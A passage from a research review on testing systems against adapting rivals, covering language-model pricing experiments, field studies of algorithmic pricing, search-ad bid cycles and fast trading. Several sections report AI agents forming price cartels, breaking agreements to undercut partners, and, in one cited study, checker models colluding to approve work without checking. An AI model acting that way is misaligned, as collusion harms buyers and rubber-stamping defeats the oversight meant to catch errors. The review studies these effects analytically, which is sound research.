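Rematched Q-learners mostly lost their high prices, which might suggest that firms can't collude tacitly if they buy different software. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four language models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its provider's cheapest model, run with reasoning off or at the lowest setting.

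Each market had four sellers and the same type of demand as before, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. A seller can profit by undercutting the others. If three sellers charge 2.05, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50, while each rival's profit falls to 0.08. The sellers received a shortened version of the profit prompt, a table of the last 20 periods, and their own plan and insight from the previous period, limited to 40 words each. They could not communicate.

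Lee tested eleven combinations of models, running each one 20 times for 200 periods. The table shows averages for the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those periods.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
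| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The index can be low even when prices are high. In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers bought nothing. On average, buyers in these markets were worse off than under a monopoly, and the sellers earned less than under competition. Individual runs also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

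Opening prices had a lasting effect. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Sellers then followed each other down for about 30 periods, after which Gemini changed its price in only 8% of periods and Claude in 3%. When a rival newly undercut them in this later phase, Gemini cut its own price in the next period 22% of the time and Claude 18%. High prices therefore seem to depend more on inertia than on punishment. However, Lee counted any undercut of a cent or more and did not test how the sellers would react to a rival that suddenly charged 1.50.

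### Do different models prevent collusion?

The mixed markets had an average index of 31% and the single-model markets 40%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the difference comes from GPT. Among markets without GPT, the three mixed ones averaged 66% and the three single-model ones 58%, and both kinds settled about equally often. The most collusive market combined Gemini and Claude.

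Two Gemini sellers raised the index of a market with DeepSeek well above 48%, the average of the two single-model markets. With two Claude sellers instead, the index reached 33%, below the corresponding average of 52%. Lee attributes the difference to Gemini's higher opening price. This explanation is tentative because none of the effects in two-model markets remains significant after correction for the number of tests.

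The market with one seller of each model is the best evidence that variety helps buyers. Its index was 2%, and half of its runs ended near the competitive profit. But one of its sellers was GPT, and only 11 of the 100 runs with any GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without. Lee did not test three different models without GPT, so either the variety of models or GPT's drifting prices could explain the result.

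*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, used a game in which two sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Together, the two experiments are fairly strong evidence against the general claim that different algorithms can't collude. The rematched Q-learners had developed their responses with one particular partner, whereas language models start with habits that can be compatible even if different companies trained them.

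### The leader earns less than its followers

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each DeepSeek seller 27% more customers and 18% more profit than each Gemini seller. Economists call this pattern price leadership. One seller keeps the market price high, and others gain by charging slightly less. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. With all four models in one market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

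An owner who compared the models in a mixed market would therefore choose DeepSeek over Gemini. In the table, DeepSeek represents a new artifact that gradually replaces Gemini.

| Share of sellers using DeepSeek | DeepSeek sellers' index | Gemini sellers' index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72% |
| 1/2 | 87% | 59% |
| 1 | 24% | – |

When half the sellers use DeepSeek, they lead the Gemini sellers by 28 percentage points. But when all sellers switch from Gemini to DeepSeek, they lose 48 points, because no Gemini sellers remain to keep the price up. As with the second network connection, comparing sellers within a mixed population favors a change that leaves them worse off once they all make it, although here buyers benefit.

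### Sellers that can send messages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent aimed to maximize its own profit and paid a wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

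Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The agreements clearly qualify, but the matching prices are weaker evidence. Competing sellers with identical costs would probably also charge identical prices, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were or how many games it ran.

Anthropic attributes the result to similarity, since agents built on the same model tend to act alike in the same situation. Acting alike doesn't always help them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents defected at the same time and lost most of their rewards. In another experiment, agents that shared limited bandwidth flooded the system with requests to get their own jobs through, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

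Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, has run several competitive experiments. In its basic test, *Vending-Bench 2*, a single model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models could email each other under pseudonyms.

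The results have changed from one model to the next:

- Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena, as Futurism reported. According to Claude World, its three rivals all agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.
- Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).
- Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.
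- Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 made agreements in July 2026 and then broke many of them.
- Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude in four games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol won three of them.

In the July games, all three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin made it the cheapest seller. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar arrangements.

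Each group played only a handful of games, too few to estimate collusion rates reliably. The results also concern explicit agreements, not tacit collusion. The silent sellers in Lee's experiment kept prices high in many runs, while the July sellers made promises and broke them. So messages may make high prices easier to arrange without making them last.

### From simulations to real use

A real firm would write its own instructions, and even a few words can affect the outcome. Lee tested only one price range, 0 to 5. Claude's fixed opening price of 2.50 is the midpoint, so a different range might have changed where its markets settled. Telling the models not to collude may not help. In the experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

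Firms could also search for a better prompt automatically. Lee completed each batch of 110 runs in under three hours, so a firm could score a hundred prompts against live copies of rivals' models in an afternoon. None of the pricing experiments described here optimized a prompt against rivals or let those rivals respond with their own searches.

The models' knowledge of economics would carry over to real use, but its effect is hard to predict. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to avoid price wars partly from public documents about antitrust, including papers like their own. They can't test this, because nobody can yet trace a model's behavior to particular training texts. The models' notes are also an unreliable guide to prices. In Lee's experiment, GPT's notes rarely mentioned cooperation or collusion, yet the all-GPT markets had the highest average price.

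The short runs seem less of a problem when the market is stable. In a pilot with single-model markets, Lee found nearly the same results after 300 periods as after 200. But costs and demand never changed in the main experiment. Sellers that have almost stopped adjusting after 30 periods might do badly if their costs rose in period 100, and adjusting to the higher costs could start a new round of undercutting.

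A firm may also replace its model while keeping the old notes. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of language models that were supposed to check each other's work but had learned to approve it without checking. When a new partner replaced one of them, the remaining model often kept approving unchecked work. The newcomer joined in as long as approval was still rewarded, even if it was a different model. Erasing the memory ended the collusion every time. The task did not involve pricing, but the result suggests that high prices could survive a change of model if the new one inherits the old one's notes.

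Providers can change a model without telling the firms that use it. Lee collected the data in two batches on consecutive days. The markets with two Gemini and two GPT sellers had an average index of 5% on the first day and 65% on the second. One such difference among eleven markets could be due to chance, but Lee could not rule out that a provider had changed a model overnight.

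## Observed markets in which several firms adapt

Researchers can't rerun a real market with one thing changed, as they can a simulated one. To estimate the effect of pricing or trading software, they have to compare firms that adopted it with similar firms or periods without it. The software may not be the cause of any difference they find. Prices may have risen around the time of adoption for an unrelated reason, or the adopters may have been different from the start.

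### German gas stations

The best-known field study of pricing software covers gas stations in Germany, where the software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that margins in local markets with two or three stations rose only if every station adopted the software.

German stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, so the price data are unusually complete. An earlier version of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) covers 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018. The average station's margin over the wholesale price was 8.3 cents per liter after tax.

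No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if its biggest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. They found 3,323 such stations, and more than half of the breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017, about when the software was launched.

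Comparing margins before and after adoption, relative to other stations, showed almost no effect. But adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, and their owners may have bought the software because of some local change that also affected margins. The researchers therefore used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but has no other connection to its margins. A brand's headquarters can subsidize new technology and train staff, but it is unlikely to do so because of conditions around one station. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents per liter, or 9%.

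The effect depended on competition within the same ZIP code.

| Local market | Change in average margin (cents per liter) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter has no competitor | 0.3 | No |
| Adopter has at least one competitor | 0.9 | Yes |
| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | No |
| Two stations, both adopt | 3.2 | Yes |

If the software had only improved forecasts of demand or wholesale prices, stations without competitors should have gained too. They did not, so the increase of 3.2 cents, or 38%, where both stations adopted it suggests that the software weakened competition.

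A trial at a single station would not have detected this effect. When only one of the two stations in a market adopted, neither the market's average margin nor the non-adopter's margin changed significantly. In the notation for adoption shares, the treated-minus-untreated difference and the spillover are both close to zero at p = 1/2, and almost all of the effect is in the third term, the change in an adopter's margin when the other station also adopts.

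The size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10% to 66% of the usual margin. Only about 100 of some 1,300 two-station markets ever had two adopters.

### Learning or fast matching

Margins hardly changed in the first six months after both stations adopted the programs, but they were 3.9 cents higher after a year. Stations in these markets also became 18 percentage points more likely to cut their price within five minutes of a rival's cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable, and they compare the delay with the slow learning of the Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues simulated.

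The software may also have matched price cuts quickly from the beginning, and the owners took a year to realize that they could charge more. Prices would look much the same under either explanation. The researchers don't know which programs the stations used, or whether both stations in a market bought the same one. A shared supplier with data from both could coordinate their prices without either program learning to collude.

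The inferred adoption dates are the weakest part of the study. If two neighbors stopped competing for a reason unrelated to adoption, both might start changing prices differently, and the test could label both as adopters. The researchers got similar results when they dropped the measure of response to rivals. This only partly addresses the problem, because the number of price changes can also depend on how hard neighbors compete.

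*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a later version of the study that replaced the size of price changes with a station's reactions to crude oil prices and local weather. These reactions are less likely to change just because two neighbors have stopped competing. About 20% of stations counted as adopters. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations, all of which adopted. The main result therefore doesn't depend on one particular way of identifying adopters.

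### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Software can also raise prices without any learning if one seller responds faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied hourly prices at five large online retailers in the United States. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* names Amazon, Walmart and Target among them. Some of the retailers changed prices weekly, some daily, and some within an hour. In a letter to the British competition regulator, MacKay and Brown report that the faster retailers reacted to price changes by slower ones and charged substantially less.

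The fast retailers charge less than the slower ones, but the model predicts that all the retailers charge more than they would if they set prices simultaneously.

For example, suppose two retailers have no costs, and each sells 10 − p + 0.8r units when it charges p and its rival charges r. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 8.33 in equilibrium. Now suppose one can change its price every hour and the other only once a week. The fast retailer's best response is 5 plus 0.4 times the slow retailer's price. If the slow retailer raises its price by 1, it can therefore expect its rival to soon raise its own by 0.4. Its sales then fall by only 0.68 units instead of 1, so it charges more than 8.33.

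| | Slow retailer's price | Fast retailer's price | Slow retailer's profit | Fast retailer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 8.33 | 8.33 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Different speeds | 10.29 | 9.12 | 72.1 | 83.1 |

The fast retailer charges less than the slow one, as in the data, but both charge more than they would if they set prices simultaneously. The slow retailer also earns more this way, so it has no reason to match its rival's speed if that would bring simultaneous pricing back. The difference in speed therefore need not start a race to be faster.

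An evaluation against a fixed background would have missed the fast retailer's gain. The best response to a rival fixed at 8.33 is still 8.33, however often the fast retailer can change its price. All of the extra profit comes from the slow retailer's reaction to being followed.

The data show that retailers differ in speed and that fast ones charge less. But a simpler explanation for the lower prices is that a large retailer with low costs can afford both to charge less and to buy advanced software. The conclusion that speed raises everyone's prices comes from the model, because the data don't include the same market with equally fast retailers.

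Assad and colleagues tested the model on German gas stations. Under the model, a station's margin should have risen when its only rival adopted the software, but they found no significant change. They suggest that the model may suit other markets better, such as online sales of cold medicine.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, a later theoretical paper by Brown and MacKay, lets the fast firm also commit to a pricing rule over several periods. The firm can then raise prices substantially, even if its rival cares only about short-run profit and cannot collude. The fast firm may earn more than its share of the profit the two would make by colluding.

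### Price wars and resets on Amazon

Independent sellers on Amazon often use repricing tools, which change prices automatically by simple rules such as undercutting the cheapest competitor. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff compared prices before and after sellers started using these tools. The sellers' own prices fell by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

Companies that make repricing tools have responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to follow. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, its competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%. This rise would almost exactly cancel the 9.67% fall if both happened in the same market, since 0.9033 × 1.114 is about 1.006.

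Suppose two sellers pay 5 for a product, and each uses a pricing tool that undercuts the other by 1 as long as any profit remains. The price soon falls to almost 5. If one tool instead jumps to 20 whenever the price reaches 10, the other follows it up to 19, because its instruction is only to be slightly cheaper. The two then undercut each other down to 10 again. The seller whose tool raises the price loses a sale or two each time, but prices now average about 15.

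The result resembles the Edgeworth cycle in the price game with limited supply, although here one seller chose the reset in advance. Musolff found that a model in which sellers choose a rule to set their prices fits the Amazon data better than the standard model of such cycles. In the online appendix, Musolff proves that a seller facing an undercutting rule earns nothing by holding its price constant above cost, because the rival always undercuts it, so the seller does better by raising its price from time to time.

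A common shock is unlikely to explain these results, because the two kinds of rule had opposite effects. If demand for a product had risen, prices should have risen around the adoption of either kind. Selective adoption is harder to rule out. A seller might buy its first repricing tool because a price war has already started, or adopt a resetting rule when prices are unusually low and about to recover anyway. In either case, the effect could look larger than it is.

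### The Project Nessie allegation

In a lawsuit filed in September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used a program called Project Nessie to identify products for which other online stores were likely to follow a price increase. Amazon began testing the program in 2010, according to the complaint, as reported by Insurance Journal (2023). Amazon raised the prices of those products and kept them high once other stores had followed, Fortune (2023) reported. The FTC says that this brought Amazon more than $1 billion in excess profit, and that Amazon switched the program off during periods of public scrutiny.

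Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle told Insurance Journal that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, which Amazon had stopped using several years earlier. He said its purpose was to keep automatic price matching from driving some prices unsustainably low.

Both accounts describe a program that factored in rivals' reactions, but they differ on what prices would have been without it. If price matching had pushed prices below a sustainable level, the program may have restored ordinary prices. If prices were already competitive, it raised them above the competitive level. A record of price increases that rivals followed would not settle this without evidence about costs.

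No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true. In 2024, Judge John H. Chun allowed all of the FTC's claims to proceed, including the one about Nessie, GeekWire reported. At that stage, the court had to accept the properly stated facts in the complaint as true, according to the *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024). In March 2025, Chun dismissed claims by Pennsylvania and New Jersey that the program violated consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *Amazon wins narrowing of US state claims over 'Project Nessie' pricing algorithms* (2025).

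Chun will hear the rest of the case without a jury. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, gives the trial date as March 29, 2027, and says the parties are still arguing over which claims and expert testimony should reach trial. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether to keep the late-March start. The FTC and the states suing with it say Amazon's pricing rules cost consumers more than $11 billion a year, but that estimate is for the whole marketplace, not for Nessie.

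### Bid cycles in search advertising

The clearest cycles in a real market appeared in early search advertising. For *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) obtained all bids placed in Overture's ad auctions for 1,000 leading search terms from June 2002 to June 2003. Advertisers bid for positions on the results page and paid roughly what they bid for each click.

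Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B. If A bids $0.60, B takes the top position with $0.61. A can no longer win it profitably, so A drops to the minimum bid of $0.05 and keeps the second position for much less. B then needs to bid only $0.06 to stay on top. The two outbid each other by a cent at a time until the bidding reaches $0.61, and the cycle starts again.

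Some advertisers used software that followed these steps. Their bids rose gradually and then dropped suddenly in a sawtooth pattern, which appeared for most search terms most of the time.

The cycles sometimes gave the top position to the advertiser who valued it less, and they could also reduce Overture's revenue. In the example, the winner pays about $0.33 per click on average if each step of the cycle lasts equally long. The winner would pay $0.60 if the price were the second-highest bid and both advertisers bid what a click was worth to them.

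To estimate the loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky treated each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value it placed on a click. They calculated revenue under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because it takes part. Under this rule, an advertiser does best to bid its true value whatever the others bid. A search for its best bid could therefore hold the other bids fixed at any level and find the same answer.

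For search terms with at least ten bidders on average, the VCG auction would have increased revenue by 7% to 9%. But across all 1,000 terms, weighted equally, the ratio of estimated VCG revenue to actual revenue averaged only 0.66. The estimates are lower bounds, since an advertiser's highest bid may be below its true value. Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the popular terms more relevant because the number of bidders was growing. Even so, the data don't show that cycles reduced Overture's revenue in most of its auctions.

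### After the auction rule changed

By 2005, Google and Yahoo both charged an advertiser according to the next-highest bid instead of its own. Under this rule, lowering a winning bid saves money only if it also changes the advertiser's position, which removes the main reason for the sudden drops. But the rule differs from the VCG auction, and an advertiser may still gain by bidding less than its true value to get a cheaper position.

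Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten search terms on two search engines about every seven minutes for almost two weeks. The median time before the top advertisement changed was 14 minutes on both. They concluded that strategic bidding was probably still widespread, since the value of a click is unlikely to change that often. They no longer had the bids, so they couldn't confirm that the changes came from bidding cycles.

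The median also makes the rankings look less stable than they were. For "arthritis" on Google, the published sequence of 15 periods has a median of 14 minutes, but one advertiser held the top position for 98% of the total time. A competitor replaced it seven times, for about seven minutes each time. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo, two advertisers alternated more evenly, holding the top position for 58% and 42% of the time. The rankings for other terms hardly changed. For example, Travelocity held the top position for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout the study.

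Some rapid reactions therefore continued under the new rule, but the evidence can't establish how much the rule reduced them. The second data set covers different search terms and contains only rankings, not bids, and advertisers' software may have improved in the meantime. The evidence from this market is strongest for the earlier cycles, because the individual bids and the known rules of the bidding software point to the same mechanism.

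### Races between fast traders

In the search auctions, a quick response could win an advertiser a few minutes in the top position. On a stock exchange, a trader may have only a few millionths of a second to act. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and then news makes the share worth £10.02. Other firms try to buy it at the old price while the seller tries to cancel the offer. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. Economists call profits from such races latency arbitrage.

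In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races using the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange. These messages include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, whereas ordinary records of completed trades show only the winner. The sample contains 2.2 billion messages about the stocks in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

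Each FTSE 100 stock had about one race per minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about half the smallest permitted price change, but races were so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimate they add about 0.5 basis points to the cost of trading, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide, they put the amount at stake at about $5 billion a year.

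Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all race wins and losses. A firm that gets slightly faster while the others stay the same can win many more races, but if all six speed up equally, the same firms keep winning and each has paid for new equipment. Other investors don't benefit either, because the prices that firms quote must still cover losses to faster traders.

The $5 billion is an estimate of what firms can win in the races, not what they spend on speed. Spending could be lower if firms expect to share the winnings unequally, and some of the equipment would be useful even without races. The global figure also depends on other markets resembling London in 2015. Still, this study needs fewer assumptions than the pricing studies to show that firms are competing, because the messages record who tried to act and who was too late.

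As with search advertising, a change in the rules could make speed less valuable. For example, an exchange could collect orders over a short interval and process them together. The researchers estimate that designs that eliminate latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They extrapolated this figure from trades under the existing rules, and it could change if traders adapt to a new design.

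### Stock predictors before and after publication

A trading strategy can also lose value because others copy it. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. It compared the returns from trading on each variable during the years the original study covered, between the end of that study's data and its publication, and after publication.

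A predictor that researchers found by chance in old data should already perform worse in the middle period, before most investors can have read about it. Compared with the original study, returns were 26% lower in that period and 58% lower after publication. The difference of 32 percentage points is the estimated effect of investors learning from the research and trading on it.

A predictor that originally earned 1% a month would therefore earn 0.74% before publication and 0.42% afterward. Fresh data from the middle period would show the first decline but not the second, because other investors had not yet reacted.

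The 26% is an upper limit for overfitting, since some investors may have learned about a predictor from early drafts or found it themselves. If so, more than 32 points of the decline come from other people's trading. The 32 points could also be too high, because trading has become cheaper and faster over the decades, which could weaken predictors whether or not anyone publishes them. The years after publication are always the latest of the three periods, so this trend would lower returns most in those years.

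Other results in the paper support the explanation that investors reacted. After publication, a predictor's returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors, as one would expect if the same investors traded on them together. Returns also remained higher among stocks that are risky or expensive to trade. Returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns, which fits both explanations, because the highest returns attract the most imitators but are also more likely to be partly luck.

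### Adaptation, common shocks and selective adoption

Researchers can deal with most shared shocks by comparing firms in the same period. A jump in the price of crude oil affects German stations with and without pricing software, so it should largely drop out of the comparison. The method works less well if the shock affects mainly the adopters. German adopters were more often in densely populated areas, so a change in city traffic might have affected them more than other stations.

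Selective adoption is a bigger problem, because firms usually buy software when they expect it to help. In Germany, the plain comparison gave almost no effect and the instrument gave 9%, so the result depends heavily on whether the instrument is valid. The instrument would be invalid if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policy in other ways at the same time. Such a change would probably also have raised margins at stations without local competitors, unless it concerned only how to respond to rivals, but margins at those stations did not rise. Similar doubts apply to Musolff's sellers, who chose their own tools, and to the large retailers, which chose their own speeds.

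Even a reliable estimate of how adoption affected prices would not identify the mechanism. Higher margins at two stations could come from programs that learned to punish undercutting, a fixed rule that matches price cuts, a shared supplier, or managers who changed the settings. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to know which program each firm used and how that program would have responded to prices that never occurred.

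The data also come from years when software took longer to develop. The Overture bids date from 2002 and 2003, the London messages from 2015, and the German prices from 2016 to 2018. They show that real firms react to each other's software, sometimes within minutes or less, but they don't show what happens when each firm can search for a new program within hours of a rival's change.

Better records would help even without an experiment. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey the pricing software that gas stations use. Such a survey would replace inferred adoption dates with actual ones and show whether neighboring stations with high margins run the same program.

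## Ways to test a system against a background that can adapt

The owner of a new system can choose which rivals to test it against before anyone depends on the result, whereas researchers who study a real market have to accept the rivals it contained. Test methods differ mainly in how freely they let those rivals change. Some vary only how many users run the new system, while others let a rival search for a way to respond to it.

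### Testing at every adoption share

An adoption sweep tests the new system at every level of adoption, from no users to all of them. If the users are interchangeable, only the number of adopters matters, so a sweep of n users requires n + 1 tests. Spang and colleagues therefore needed eleven tests for ten applications. A sweep measures the total effect and the spillover directly, and it reveals reversals like the one between CUBIC and BBR.

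If the users differ, it also matters which of them adopt, so the number of settings to test rises to 2ⁿ. That is 1,024 settings for ten users and more than a billion for thirty. Grouping similar users greatly reduces the number. If thirty connections fall into three groups of ten, and those within a group have the same round-trip time, only the number of adopters in each group matters. That number can range from 0 to 10, which leaves 11³ = 1,331 settings.

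An owner who can't run a full sweep could test just four settings: no adopters, one, all but one, and all. In the simplified CUBIC and BBR example, this would show that the first connection to switch to BBR gains by switching, and that the last one using CUBIC gains by staying with it. The owner would then know that neither algorithm takes over completely, but not where the mixture settles.

In a sweep, every user runs either the old program or the new one, so the method can't show what happens when a rival responds with a third program.

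### Limits on harm to incumbents

*Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) proposed a limit on the harm a new congestion-control algorithm may do to existing traffic. Let x be a connection's performance before a competitor arrives and y its performance afterward. Harm is (x − y)/x for measures where more is better, such as throughput, and (y − x)/y for measures where less is better, such as delay. If a video call drops from 15 to 10 Mb/s when a roommate starts a download, the throughput harm is 0.33.

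Some harm is unavoidable on a shared link, so the proposed limit is that a newcomer may harm an incumbent no more than the incumbents already harm each other.

In the example of ten applications sharing 10 units of capacity, nine applications with one connection each get 1.11 units before the tenth joins. If the tenth opens one connection, each of the nine drops to 1.00, a harm of 10%. If it opens two, each drops to 0.91, a harm of 18%. The second connection therefore fails the test, even though it raises the tenth application's own share by 82% when the others keep one connection each.

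Different kinds of traffic make the limit harder to define. Suppose a large transfer and a short one both use the old algorithm, and the large one takes 75% of the link. The short transfer then does a harm of 0.25 and suffers 0.75. Ware and colleagues considered three limits for a new algorithm that carries the short transfer:

- It may do as much harm as the most damaging traffic that uses the old algorithm. This is too loose, because one rare but destructive use would excuse any newcomer.
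- It may do only as much harm as the old algorithm did in the same role, here 0.25. This is too strict, because short transfers could never escape their disadvantage.
- It may do as much harm as the short transfer previously did or suffered, whichever is greater, here 0.75. The researchers preferred this version but thought it needed more work.

A harm limit also changes as the incumbents change. If applications with two connections spread despite the test, they become the new baseline, and the next application with two connections passes. An application with three would cause a harm of 0.14 and fail, but three connections would also become acceptable if enough people used them. So the limit can stop an arms race only if someone enforces it from the beginning.

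Harm doesn't measure how equally connections share a link. In *Fair-Aurora* (2026), one version of a learned controller got 5.2 times as much throughput as CUBIC but caused an average harm of only 0.12. If those averages are representative, CUBIC used less than a fifth of the link when running alone, so the learned controller mostly used capacity that CUBIC had left idle.

The result also depends heavily on network conditions. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore used an automated search for the conditions in which a new algorithm does the most harm. They subtracted the harm that equal sharing would cause, which leaves 0.08 in the example with two connections. With 300 experiments, the search found settings almost as harmful as those from a sweep of 3,500, with a median difference of 28% among the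 worst 100. At three minutes per experiment, the search takes 15 hours of network time instead of 175.

Short tests can miss much of the harm. In one setting, a CUBIC connection shared a 200 Mb/s link with two BBRv3 connections. CUBIC averaged 22.7 Mb/s over three minutes, but only 4.2 Mb/s once the shares had stabilized.

A harm test can rule out an artifact but can't show that it is worth adopting. Pacing would pass because it helps the other connections, even though it hurts its first users. The existing systems also keep their current software throughout the test.

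### Staged rollouts and switchbacks

Companies usually release new software in stages, for example to 1% of traffic, then 10%, then 50%. Spang and colleagues suggest using these stages to look for interference between users. At each stage, the company compares treated users with untreated ones, and both groups with traffic from before the release. If users don't affect each other, the difference between the two groups stays the same at every stage, and the untreated users' results don't change.

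Testing software through a staged release takes little extra work, because the company was going to release it anyway. But traffic also changes for other reasons, such as weekends and holidays, and in a before-and-after comparison those changes can look like effects of the software. Staged releases also understate the benefit of artifacts, such as pacing, that help only once many people use them.

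A switchback test avoids both problems by alternating between versions. The experimenter picks one network whose traffic doesn't mix with the rest, divides time into intervals, and randomly assigns each interval to the old or the new version. Spang and colleagues recommend running the assigned version on 90% to 99% of the traffic in each interval, which leaves enough of the other version to measure spillover. They suggest intervals of about a day, because traffic from one interval can affect the start of the next.

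They checked both methods by selecting days from the paired-link data they had collected at Netflix. For the staged release, they used the mostly unlimited link on Wednesday and Thursday and the mostly limited one from Friday to Sunday. For the switchback, they alternated links daily. The switchback estimates were close to the paired-link results, which fell within the switchback's confidence intervals for every measure. The ordinary A/B tests, by contrast, had shown throughput falling when it actually rose. The staged estimates were reasonable for most measures but biased for throughput, canceled starts and retransmissions, probably because all the weekend days fell after the change.

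This is good evidence that switchbacks can remove the bias, but Netflix did not run one live. Effects carried over between days might have distorted a live test. It would also need many days, since each interval provides roughly one data point.

A switchback would work less well for a pricing rule whose rivals learn slowly. In earlier rematching experiments that Luo and colleagues cite, Q-learners needed about 40,000 periods to restore high prices. A one-day interval contains only 96 periods of 15 minutes, so the test would measure the rule's effect on rivals that had barely begun to adapt.

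### Training an opponent against the finished artifact

A best-response test gives the rival as much time as it needs. The tester freezes the artifact, puts it in the evaluator, and searches for the opponent that does best against it. In a symmetric game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the artifact's exploitability is

E(a) = max over b of u(b, a),

where u(b, a) is the opponent's average gain. In a market, the tester needs to report both sides' profits, because a rival's best reply may also benefit the artifact.

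In the price game with two sellers that can each supply 6 units, the test reverses the ranking of fixed prices.

| Artifact's fixed price | Profit if the rival stays at 10 | Rival's best response | Profit after that response |
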